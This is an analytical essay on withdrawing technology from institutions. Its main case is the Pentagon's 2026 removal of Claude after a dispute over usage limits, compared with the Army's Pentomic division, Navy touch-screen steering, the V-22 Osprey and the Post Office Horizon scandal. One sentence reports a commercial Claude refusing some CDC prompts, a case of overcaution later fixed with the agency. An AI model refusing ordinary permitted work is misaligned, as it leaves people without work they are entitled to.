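Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its limits on military use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. Pentagon officials denied wanting to use Claude for either purpose, but said a supplier should have no veto over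 lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, led the talks and feared that the model might stop working during a mission.

Anthropic's safety judgment was therefore about two uses it wanted to rule out, not the work Claude was already doing. The company told the court that its government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance, and the government did not dispute this. The nearest thing to a malfunction in the court's account came in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

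### Three deadlines

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the military six months to stop. The same day, Defense Secretary Hegseth said he was labeling the company a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). The label lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts if its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage.

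Sources date the designation differently because Hegseth made it in stages. An appeals court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) dates his formal determination to March 3. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon notified Anthropic on March 4. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates the designation to March 5.

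The deadline for removing Claude also moved. The original six months would have ended on August 27. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave everyone 180 days, until September 2. On April 2 she signed an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) notes that the April version no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk." A federal judge in California had ruled for Anthropic a week earlier, which may explain the change.

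The memos that Breaking Defense obtained show how the order reached the contractors of one organization, the Air Force Research Laboratory.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth announces the ban | February 27 | 0 |
| Davies signs the first removal memo | March 6 | 7 |
| Davies signs the second memo | April 2 | 34 |
| The Air Force issues its own order | May 21 | 83 |
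| The laboratory sends contractors a formal notice | July 9 | 132 |
| Contractors must report where they use Claude | August 1 | 155 |
| Contractors must have removed it | September 1 | 186 |
| Pentagon-wide deadline | September 29 | 214 |

The order took 132 days to move down the hierarchy, and the laboratory's contractors then had 54 days from this notice to find and remove Claude. The Air Force's order was less than a page long, and nobody explained why it took until May. Some contractors had received an earlier notice, and all of them could follow the news, but a company is unlikely to pay engineers to rebuild its software until a customer tells it the requirements.

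On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was talking about classified systems but didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. In October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), published on October 20, says that use ended more than a month after Hegseth's deadline and that nobody had explained the delay. Davies's second memo accounts for most of the delay. Measured against September 29, the Pentagon was at most three weeks late and may have been on time.

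### Estimates and outcome

The day before the ban, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military might need three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool onto its classified networks, and 12 months or longer to replace what Claude did. Joe Saunders, head of the defense contractor RunSafe Security, said in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. On March 17, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

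The actual figure, roughly seven months, falls between these estimates, which measured different things. The three-month estimate was for getting a first substitute, and it was probably optimistic. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems in June. Saunders's estimate was for certification, and Anthropic's 18 months of vetting suggests it was realistic for a company starting from nothing.

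The likely replacements, OpenAI, Google and xAI, already had Pentagon contracts worth $200 million each, awarded in July 2025 at the same time as Anthropic's. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. The president and the defense secretary had also publicly ordered the change. An agency that asked for a new supplier through the usual channels should expect a wait closer to Saunders's.

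Seven months is also only the time the Pentagon took to stop using Claude. The exit time was longer if the replacements did not yet do the work acceptably at that point. Michael said the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, but he had led the fight against Anthropic and offered no measurements.

### Certification and rebuilt workflows

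Security officials have to approve any software before it runs on a classified network. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, calls software changes there "excruciating" and says that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Defense One's sources said operators would also have to reconfigure the data they fed to the model, reconsider how they shared data with intelligence agencies that used Claude, and check that each replacement did what the military expected.

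Developers at Palantir and the Pentagon had also built tools that relied on Claude. Two of Reuters' sources said Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of the prompts and workflows in Maven. A workflow is a series of automated tasks, and its author usually adjusts the instructions by trial and error to suit a particular model. One of the sources said Palantir would have to substitute another model and rebuild parts of the software. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, developers had made agents, programs that use a model to work through a task in several steps, to sift large amounts of data. They expected to lose those agents in the move away from Claude.

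A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were still creating workflows with Claude after the order to remove it. Each new workflow added to the work of removing Claude.

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was still fairly limited. According to Kahn, Claude worked mostly like a chatbot on top of existing software and could not itself set off a weapon. The military had used it for less than two years and had no career field or doctrine built specifically around it. An institution that had organized itself around one model for a decade could not count on being able to stop using it in seven months.

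### Finding every use

In February the Pentagon did not know how widely it used Claude. Defense One reported that the Pentagon was asking its commands to describe their use. Contractors' use was even harder to determine, because software companies build on one another's products. A firm that buys a planning tool may not know that the tool sends its questions to Claude. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that contractors might also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*).

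Davies's March memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify that they had removed everything by the deadline. That left the search to thousands of companies, and each could certify the removal only of what it knew about.

The ban Hegseth first announced covered any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later limited it to work on defense contracts. A company could therefore keep using Claude in its work for civilian customers, provided it could tell that work from its defense work.

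The government argued that a complete ban was simpler than sorting safe uses from unsafe ones, and the appeals court agreed. In an opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court wrote that Hegseth chose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining how each contractor used Claude. Although a complete ban saves the Pentagon from judging each use, someone still has to find every use before removing it. For the Air Force laboratory's contractors, that search was due to take until August.

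### Waiting for a settlement

Many of the people who had to remove Claude thought it was the best tool available and doubted that the ban would last. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters that the agency would delay the removal because it expected an agreement before the six months were up. Contractors were considering whether to switch fully to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

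Delay can be sensible for each team and still harm the whole effort. A team that needs 8 weeks to rebuild its workflows and has 26 weeks until the deadline can wait until week 18 and still finish on time. If the two sides settle in week 15, waiting will have saved it from doing unnecessary work. Every team has the same reason to wait, so they all ask the same few security reviewers for approval in the last eight weeks, and many finish late. A deadline that has already moved twice encourages them to wait longer.

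They had reason to hope, because the government kept talking with Anthropic after the ban. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that in early March Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "productive conversations" with the Pentagon about either continuing to work together or arranging a smooth transition. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract right after the ban, and that in August the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that on September 3 a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklisting after comments by Howard Lutnick, another member of the administration.

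The court rulings were also mixed. The California judge ruled for Anthropic on March 26, but in April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law, so contractors still had to comply (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* describes both rulings). On August 27, the day the original six months would have ended, the California court struck down the designation it had been considering. The appeals court upheld the other designation on September 25, four days before the final deadline, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

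A contractor who waited for the courts would therefore have had four days left to remove Claude. The California judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, so a win for Anthropic would have freed contractors from the ban without requiring the Pentagon to use Claude again. The legal uncertainty has continued since the removal. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court probably would.

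One official told Reuters that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this," but also called the change wasteful. Staff would presumably have had less reason to stall if the Pentagon had found a dangerous fault and explained it, although people who like a tool may also doubt a report that it is unsafe.

### Exemptions and work by hand

Davies allowed exemptions for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists." To get one, a unit had to submit a plan for limiting the risk, and only she could approve it. Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests."

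Limiting exemptions to units without a viable alternative is reasonable, but it favors units that scrapped their older tools. They can ask to keep Claude, while units that kept those tools running must give it up. An institution that grants an exemption could require the unit to rebuild its fallback by a fixed date, so that it needs the exemption only once.

Davies also told officials to start with the systems that support the most critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. Those are the systems to protect first if a model might fail at a bad moment, but they are also where a hurried replacement could do the most damage and where units could most easily argue that they had no alternative.

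Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran. Under the rule for stopping at once, this makes sense if officials expected little harm from a few more months of use, or if stopping would have been very disruptive because they had few alternatives. Michael's account supports the second explanation. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president had used Claude. Michael says he then realized how dependent the Pentagon was on one supplier and told Hegseth. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), he calls this "a whoa moment for the whole leadership".

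The Pentagon could phase Claude out gradually only because the model kept running. Amodei had offered several times to help move the military to another supplier, and the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep providing the model for up to six months. The California court also found that Anthropic could not switch off the deployed versions. The Pentagon would not have had this time if its supplier had gone bankrupt or if a fault had made every further day of use dangerous.

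In a few places, people went back to doing the work themselves. One official said that staff who had used Claude to query large datasets now sometimes did it by hand in tools such as Microsoft Excel. The official didn't say how much longer this took or how many errors it produced, so the account shows only that people could do some of the work without Claude at short notice.

### Was Claude still in Maven?

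Michael said on September 10 that all Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago." BBC sources said Claude was still in Maven in late September. The public record does not show which account is right.

Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir might have made another model the default while some older workflows still used Claude, or one command might have switched later than the others. Michael may also have meant that the main tasks had moved, while the BBC's sources meant that the model was still present. If the Pentagon was still testing replacements in June, though, a move completed "months" before September 10 must have happened quickly or started with Maven.

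Michael was well placed to know, since his directorate now had the authority to approve Maven for military networks. He also had an interest in reporting success, and anonymous sources may have had their own reasons to say the opposite. A log of each system's weekly requests to the old model would be a better test. An institution can call the removal complete once that number has stayed at zero through a full cycle of its work, including quarterly tasks.

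### Quick to swap, slow to relearn

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." According to the magazine, the swap takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the model takes much longer. The swap also can't begin until the new model has passed its security review.

People who use a model for months learn which questions it handles badly and which answers need a second look. A new model makes different mistakes, and Kahn worries that users will keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the new ones. She thinks the risk of trusting the model too much is slightly higher early in a transition. That risk should be greatest among the heaviest users, who built the most elaborate workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best.

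Early opinions of the replacements are mixed. One IT contractor told Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, while Michael said in September that Maven's users found Grok much faster than Claude or ChatGPT. Both could be true, since a model can be faster but less consistent, and xAI may have improved Grok between the two remarks. Neither remark shows how the switch affected the quality of the work. Measuring that would take a test with planted errors.

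Staff can still use a tool at home after their employer removes it from official systems. One official told DefenseScoop in September that they paid for Claude themselves and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference mainly to features missing from the Pentagon's unclassified platform, including any way to build agents. Staff who face such a gap will be tempted to take some of their work home.

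### If every model had the fault

The Pentagon replaced Claude with rival models but never tried to withdraw AI altogether, and it came to rely on AI more in the meantime. Maven's users roughly doubled between January and September, and one official told Vincent that they now refused to look at any work their staff had not run through AI at least once.

Michael said in September that "one of the mistakes" was that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model." Using several suppliers would not protect the Pentagon from a fault that all the models share, which is a realistic possibility because the models learn from similar data by similar methods. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

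If testers found that the same kind of forged report could trick every available model, certification would matter less, since there would be no new model to approve. Staff could switch to Excel the same day. The search for hidden uses would be much larger, because contractors would have to look for every language model, not just one company's. Almost any unit could truthfully say that it had no viable alternative, so Davies's test for exemptions would let most use continue.

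The longest step would be finding and training people. In March, Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in the war with Iran, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. Without such a model, commanders would need far more analysts or would have to process far fewer targets. They could reduce the number of targets immediately, but would find that hard to defend during a war.

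OpenAI, Google and xAI all stood to gain from a quick replacement when the Pentagon dropped Claude, but no AI company would gain if the Pentagon gave up language models altogether. The engineers who know the systems best mostly work for AI companies, which would have a strong incentive to offer a repaired model instead. The staff who waited for a settlement in 2026 would probably wait for the repair.

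## Military changes that were later undone

The Pentagon stopped using Claude in 2026 by switching to other AI models. Armed services have sometimes gone further and given up a new way of working for something close to the old one. The US Army did this in the early 1960s when it gave up divisions it had designed for atomic war, and the US Navy did it on a smaller scale when it decided to bring back physical controls on its ships. By contrast, three services still fly the V-22 Osprey, which has a troubled safety record. Two of them had retired the aircraft it replaced years before the Osprey had four fatal accidents in 2022 and 2023.

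### Why services reject some innovations

Magula's dissertation uses two factors to explain why military services keep some peacetime innovations but adopt others and soon reject them. The first, "integrative capacity", is the degree to which a service controls its way of fighting, equipment and organization, which have to change together. The second, "concept validation", is rigorous testing before the service introduces the change across the force. Services that skip the testing or divide authority over the change are more likely to adopt something they later have to undo.

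Magula tests this on eight cases, whose later histories differ widely.

| Innovation | What happened later |
|---|---|
| German armored warfare, 1919–39 | The army kept its tank divisions until 1945 |
| British armored warfare, 1919–39 | The army had to rebuild its tank divisions during the war |
| US Army Pentomic division, 1950s | The Army replaced it from 1962 |
| US Marine Corps vertical envelopment (landing troops by helicopter behind enemy defenses), 1950s | The Marines still use it |
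| US Navy Polaris (nuclear missiles on submarines), 1950s | The Navy replaced the missile with newer ones and still has missile submarines |
| US Air Force Atlas (an early intercontinental missile), 1950s | The Air Force retired it as a weapon in 1965 and kept newer missiles |
| US Army Active Defense doctrine, 1976 | The Army replaced it in 1982 |
| US Army AirLand Battle doctrine, 1982 | The Army fought the 1991 Gulf War with it |

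Whether an innovation lasted can depend on how broadly one defines it. The Atlas missile was in service for only about six years, but the United States still has intercontinental missiles.

Magula finds that the presence or absence of the two capacities matched the outcome in all eight cases. However, the sample is small, Magula chose it, and six of the cases are American. Knowing what happened afterwards also makes it hard to judge impartially how rigorous a test was. Finally, the theory explains why services reject innovations but not how easily they can do so, and a service that realizes it made a mistake may have nothing to go back to.

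### The Pentomic division

President Eisenhower's defense policy relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which mainly benefited the Air Force. The Army shrank from 20 divisions in 1953 to 14 by 1961, and its yearly budget fell from $16 billion to $9.3 billion, according to *The U.S. Army Division in the Twentieth Century*, a RAND study. The Army needed a role in atomic war. "You had to show you could live with nuclear weapons," General James Gavin said years later, as quoted in *The Airborne Mafia*, a book about the Army's paratroop generals.

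Army leaders imagined a limited war in which both sides fired small atomic weapons at each other's troops. A single weapon could destroy a closely packed regiment, so units would have to spread out, gather quickly to attack, and scatter again before the enemy could strike.

Since about 1940, an infantry division had consisted of three regiments with three battalions each. General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, replaced these with five battle groups, each larger than a battalion but smaller than a regiment. A battle group had four rifle companies, later five, and planners expected it to be able to fight alone in any direction. The new structure was called "Pentomic," from the Greek word for five and "atomic." The new infantry division had about 13,500 soldiers, at least 3,000 fewer than before.

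The 101st Airborne Division converted first, in September 1956, and Taylor presented the design to the public the next month. Time reported that the Army would reorganize its other 18 active divisions within two years, but the armored divisions kept most of their Second World War structure and gained a battery of nuclear rockets.

The new divisions were hard to command. The Army had removed a layer of headquarters, so a division commander had to deal directly with about sixteen units. The colonel in charge of a battle group had to coordinate five rifle companies along with mortars, tanks, artillery and scouts. Planners had counted on better radios to make this possible, but the radios were not ready.

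A pentomic division also had only enough armored carriers to move one battle group at a time, so it could not gather and scatter quickly. It had less conventional firepower than the old division, and Williams (2022) reports in *The Rise and Fall of the Pentomic Army* that it cost about 35% more per soldier. More fundamentally, war games suggested that once either side used one atomic weapon, the exchange would quickly grow into a large one, so the limited atomic war the division was meant for might never happen.

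### Tests that could not reveal the faults

The Army had tested its ideas before adopting the design. More than 100,000 soldiers took part in Exercise Sage Brush in Louisiana in late 1955. Earlier trials in Texas and Georgia seemed to show that a division commander could control five main units instead of three.

The RAND study describes the Army's testing of the division as incomplete and often unrealistic. In two exercises in 1955, commanders could use only the atomic strikes already in the script, so the Army did not find out how such strikes would affect the movement of its troops. During Sage Brush, the umpires left out casualties from radioactive fallout, and the players used imaginary atomic weapons indiscriminately. Knowing only that the Army had tested the division would therefore have misled an assessor.

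The Army also lacked control over much of what the design required. It depended on the Air Force for long-range transport and on the administration for money and troops, and the administration was cutting both. The Army shrank from about 1,026,000 soldiers in 1956 to 862,000 in 1959. By Magula's two criteria, the division was unlikely to last.

The Army neglected its older capabilities to pay for the new one, which also fits the theory in *Military Magic*. In fiscal 1957 it spent more than 43% of its research and development budget on missiles and atomic weapons, compared with 4.5% on vehicles and 4.3% on artillery.

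### How the Army reversed the change

When the Army approved the Pentomic design in 1956, it planned to review the design within five years. In January 1959 General Bruce Clarke, who led the command responsible for training and organizing the Army's forces in the United States, ordered a study of what should come next. The resulting proposal relied heavily on armored vehicles. In December 1960 the Army's vice chief of staff, General Clyde Eddleman, judged it not versatile enough for the Army's worldwide tasks and asked for another proposal.

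The second study took only about three months because staff at the Army's schools had already done much of the work. It proposed a design called ROAD, for Reorganization Objective Army Division. The chief of staff, General George Decker, approved it in the spring of 1961, and President Kennedy announced it in May. Two divisions began forming under the new design in February 1962 and were ready by October. The others converted between January 1963 and May 1964.

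The exit time, from the president's announcement to the last conversion, was therefore about three years. Recognizing the problem and choosing a replacement had already taken more than two years. International crises caused some of the delay after May 1961, because the Army had to deal with them before it could reorganize.

Officers who have promoted a system do not always defend it. Eddleman helped present the Pentomic division to the public in 1956, but four years later he ordered the study that led to its replacement, ROAD. Career interests may have favored the reversal, because the Pentomic design had abolished the infantry battalion, the unit that a lieutenant colonel normally commands. ROAD restored the battalion, which, according to the RAND study, solved a problem in the professional development of majors and lieutenant colonels.

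### What the Army still had

The ROAD division had three brigades, each able to command a varying mix of battalions. It resembled the three-regiment division of the Second World War and took much of its flexibility from the armored divisions. The Pentomic reorganization had left the armored divisions largely unchanged, so the Army still had a working example of the kind of structure it wanted.

The Army also still had people who knew the old structure, because most senior officers had fought in the Second World War or Korea. In May 1961 Major General Harold Johnson told the Army's staff college that the structure they were returning to was "one with which most of us have a reasonable degree of familiarity." The infantry's equipment had changed so little that, according to *The Airborne Mafia*, a veteran of the Second World War would have been comfortable with any of it.

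The older doctrine survived because the Army never finished writing the new one. The Army's main field manual dated from 1954, and the supplements of 1956 and 1958 did not cover the new organization. Officers worked out how to fight an atomic war mostly in journal articles and books. *The Airborne Mafia* treats the unfinished doctrine as one reason the reform failed. Because the new doctrine was unfinished, the Army also had less to undo.

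Accounts differ on how well soldiers kept their conventional skills. Williams writes that troops in the battle groups trained mainly for conventional war and expected to adjust to atomic tactics as they went. *The Airborne Mafia* states that units were never well prepared for anything except nuclear war. From 1957 the staff college also taught the atomic battlefield as the normal case. These claims are compatible if soldiers still knew how to fight a conventional battle but served in divisions without the vehicles, radios and firepower to win one. The soldiers' skills mattered more for reversing the change, because the Army could reorganize its units faster than it could retrain everyone in them.

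Kennedy's new strategy of "flexible response" called for forces that could fight wars of any size, which gave the Army political support for dropping the Pentomic design. But Byler (2020), in *The Pentomic Transition*, argues that the mobile, flexible force the Pentomic planners intended would have suited Kennedy's strategy better than Eisenhower's. The Army therefore dropped the design partly because its actual divisions could not do what the planners intended, and not only because the president had changed.

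The shortages that weakened the Pentomic division probably also made the change easier to undo. If the Army had received its new radios and aircraft, rewritten its manual and spent fifteen years promoting officers who had served only in battle groups, going back would have taken much longer. An institution that only partly adopts a new system may get poor results, but it keeps more of what it would need to return to the old one.

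The reversal did not recover the years of research money that the Army had spent on missiles and could have spent on tanks, rifles and helicopters. The Army had also neglected the fight against guerrillas, and at the start of the 1960s it had no adequate doctrine for one. It was fortunate not to face a major war while it had the Pentomic divisions. General Paul Freeman, who later held Clarke's former command, said he shuddered whenever he thought of them.

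### Physical controls on Navy ships

On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. *Machine Failing*, a Texas National Security Review article about software and military accidents, traces the collision partly to the ship's touch-screen steering system.

About an hour before the collision, the captain had switched the system to a backup mode that let crew members in different parts of the ship take over the steering. This left the crew confused about which station controlled which propeller. The touch screens also gave less physical feedback than mechanical throttles. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision." The crew were also badly short of sleep and poorly trained on the system.

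The Navy had good reason to suspect the design earlier. Crews regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The captain had become used to backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. The Navy modernized the system without consulting its own specialists in how people use equipment, who could have warned about such problems.

The Navy initially blamed the crew and dismissed the ship's top officers. It then surveyed the crews of its surface ships, who "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls. In August 2019 it announced that it would add physical throttles and simplify the touch screens. It kept Northrop Grumman, whose original contract it had announced in 2008, as the contractor.

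The Navy decided on a partial withdrawal, restoring an older control for one task and keeping the rest of the system. Even so, the decision took two years, and ships had to keep sailing with the touch screens until the new throttles arrived. Software updates can reach many ships quickly, but workers have to install throttles on each ship by hand.

In other respects the change was easy. Sailors already knew how to use a throttle, and the Navy did not have to rewrite its doctrine or create a career field. The users also wanted the older method back. When the Pentagon removed Claude, by contrast, many users thought they were losing the best tool they had, and some put off removing it. Users can be wrong about which tool is safer, but a withdrawal goes faster when they cooperate.

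An institution can reverse a mistake without changing the process that produced it. *Machine Failing* criticizes the Navy on this point, finding no evidence that crews would have a say in the new design while it was still easy to change, and expects similar accidents if they do not.

### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an airplane. The Marine Corps, the Air Force and the Navy use it, and Bloomberg Law's *V-22 Osprey Accidents Rose In Last Two Years, Watchdog Says* (2025) describes it as a $56 billion program. It is now one of the Marines' main means of vertical envelopment, which is among the lasting innovations in Magula's study.

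Three Osprey accidents killed 12 service members within 18 months, and in September 2023 the Navy's aviation command began a comprehensive review, according to The Air Current. Two months later an Air Force Osprey crashed near Yakushima, Japan, killing eight more. The services grounded the entire fleet from December 2023 to March 2024. When flights resumed, Ospreys had to stay within about 30 minutes of a suitable airfield, which ruled out some missions.

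The Navy released its review on December 12, 2025, the same day as GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025). The Navy found that people had often identified risks without working to resolve them. According to GAO, 28 of the 34 known risks from possible part failures were specific to the Osprey and rated serious or medium. Their median age was about nine years. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, the Marine Corps and the Air Force had between 36% and 88% more serious Osprey accidents per flight hour than they had averaged over the previous eight years.

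The military does not expect to finish fixing two of the mechanical problems until 2033 and 2034, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). GAO attributes the delays partly to engineering costs and partly to the difficulty of agreeing on priorities among services with fleets of different sizes. It also found that the Pentagon had not established who was responsible for making sure known risks were addressed. The Pentagon accepted all five of GAO's recommendations, but all were still open in July 2026.

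Defenders of the aircraft think this account is unfair. SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025) cites a ten-year rate for the Marine version of about 3.4 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, in the middle of the range for Marine aircraft. It adds that older helicopters have had as many fatal accidents or more. But GAO found that from 2015 to 2024 the Osprey's rate of serious accidents was generally higher than the averages for other Navy, Marine and Air Force aircraft.

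Part of the disagreement is about which accidents to count. GAO combines the two most severe classes, which include any accident with at least $600,000 of damage, and SLDinfo objects that this is a poor measure of the aircraft's own safety. A few accidents could also change a fleet's ranking, because at 3.4 accidents per 100,000 hours, a fleet that flies 50,000 hours a year would have only one or two a year. If SLDinfo is right, returning to older helicopters might save no lives, and keeping the Osprey could be a sound choice rather than a result of lock-in.

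When the three services grounded the Osprey fleet, only the Navy still had the older aircraft that the Osprey was replacing. The Air Force had retired its MH-53 special operations helicopters in 2008, and the Marines had retired their CH-46 helicopters by 2015. The Navy had begun using the Osprey much later, to carry people and cargo to aircraft carriers. It still had the C-2 Greyhound, the propeller plane that used to do this work, and relied on it during the grounding.

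A permanent grounding would therefore have harmed the Marines far more than the Navy. They would have had to move troops in their remaining helicopters, accept a shorter range, or give up some missions. The CH-46 was old and had its own limits, and the Marines could hardly have kept it forever. But they had no comparable substitute, and buying and crewing one would have taken years. The Navy would be in much the same position after retiring the C-2, which it planned to do in 2026.

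### Comparing the cases

| | Pentomic division | Touch-screen throttles | V-22 Osprey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving fallback | Armored divisions with a similar structure, experienced officers, the 1954 manual | Sailors who knew mechanical controls | C-2 planes for the Navy; no direct predecessor for the Marines or Air Force |
| Time taken | About 3 years from announcement to last conversion | 2 years from collision to decision, then installation | No withdrawal ordered; repairs due to continue until 2034 |
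| Who had authority | The Army's leaders, with the president's approval | The Navy | Three services and a joint program office |
| Pressure from a war or rival | Soviet threat and crises, but no major war | Ships needed for daily operations | No major US war during the grounding, but steady demand for transport |

The comparison suggests that a surviving fallback and a single chain of command both make reversal easier. It cannot show which matters more, because the Army and the Navy had both when they reversed their changes, while the Osprey's users had divided authority and, mostly, no direct fallback. The changes also differ in size, since fitting throttles to a ship is a much smaller task than reorganizing a division.

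A fallback makes it possible to withdraw a system, but somebody still has to conclude that the harm justifies withdrawing it. The Navy had a fallback for the Osprey and still went back to flying the aircraft. It also had less reason to stop, since GAO recorded no serious accidents with the Navy's version from its introduction in fiscal 2021 through fiscal 2024.

None of the three cases involved a rival gaining an advantage from the same technology. The Army could give up the Pentomic division without fearing that the Soviet Union would win with one. A service that thought its opponent was benefiting from AI would find it harder to accept withdrawing its own system, even with a good fallback.

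Withdrawing an AI system could resemble any of these cases. If an AI function has replaced one control that everyone still knows how to use, removing it should be like restoring a throttle. If a headquarters has adopted an AI platform but still has experienced staff and a current manual, its position is closer to that of the Army in 1961. If the institution has already shut down the platform's predecessors, the Osprey is the better comparison.

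A slow repair gives an institution in that last position time to rebuild a fallback. Half of the Osprey's 28 unresolved risks had been open for about nine years or more, longer than the Army took to adopt and abandon the Pentomic division. If engineers say a fault will take eight years to fix, the institution can have a fallback ready by then in case the repair fails.

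## Public computer systems withdrawn late or kept in use

People harmed by a public agency's computer system can sue, and the government may hold an inquiry with the power to demand documents. Civilian cases therefore tend to leave fuller records than military ones. Two of the best documented are Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments.

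Horizon is conventional software for tills and branch accounts, and Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, so neither is an AI system. They are still relevant to withdrawing AI systems because in both cases officials trusted a computer's output over the people who disputed it, and had reasons to keep the system running. An AI system's faults may be even harder to prove, since there may be no faulty line of code to find.

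The records also help distinguish institutions that will not accept evidence that their system is faulty from those that accept it but cannot work without the system, two failures that look alike from outside. A better fallback does little if managers deny the fault, and an agency that has no other way to do its work gains little from an independent investigation.

### Horizon and the prosecutions

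The Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters run most branches as their own businesses, and they had to cover any shortfall in the accounts. Because of faults, Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money anyway, and from 2000 to 2015 it prosecuted subpostmasters over these shortfalls. According to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*, a public inquiry found that the scandal had affected at least 10,000 people and that there was a "real possibility" it had caused 13 suicides.

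Computer Weekly first published subpostmasters' complaints about the Post Office's Horizon system in May 2009. The Post Office launched an external review in 2012 but ended the review's working group in March 2015, the day before a potentially damaging report. In November 2018, during a lawsuit by more than 500 subpostmasters, a director admitted that Horizon had errors and that the Post Office had not shared the details with its branches.

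In December 2019, High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. He found that the version used until 2010 was far from robust, but the version running in 2019 was much better. Running Horizon after the judgment was therefore probably less harmful than running it before, although Computer Weekly reported in early 2026 that it still produced discrepancies.

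Until 2015, the main failure was that the Post Office was unwilling to restrict how it used Horizon. It could not easily have run its branches without the system, but it could have kept the tills running and stopped treating their figures as proof of theft. That would have been a much smaller step than replacing Horizon, and the branches carried on working when the prosecutions ended.

The Post Office had little reason to act sooner because other people bore the harm. Subpostmasters often paid the false shortfalls out of their own money, so a fault could bring the Post Office income. The Post Office behaved as if w, the weight given to harm in the earlier rule for stopping at once, were close to zero. A 1999 legal rule also let courts presume that a computer was working properly unless the defendant showed otherwise, which few subpostmasters could do.

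The cost became visible only later and fell largely on the government. Lloyd (2026) reports in *Post Office scandal* that about 87% of compensation claims had been settled by October 2026, and gives a figure of more than £1.7 billion.

### Why Horizon is still running

Computer Weekly reported that by the end of the lawsuit the Post Office knew it needed to replace Horizon. The Post Office first planned to move the existing system from Fujitsu's data centres to the cloud by March 2023, according to its procurement notice *IT services* (2021). The move ran into technical problems that it could not afford to solve. In a later notice, *Extension of the Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services*, the Post Office announced a return to Fujitsu's data centres, which now needed refurbishing.

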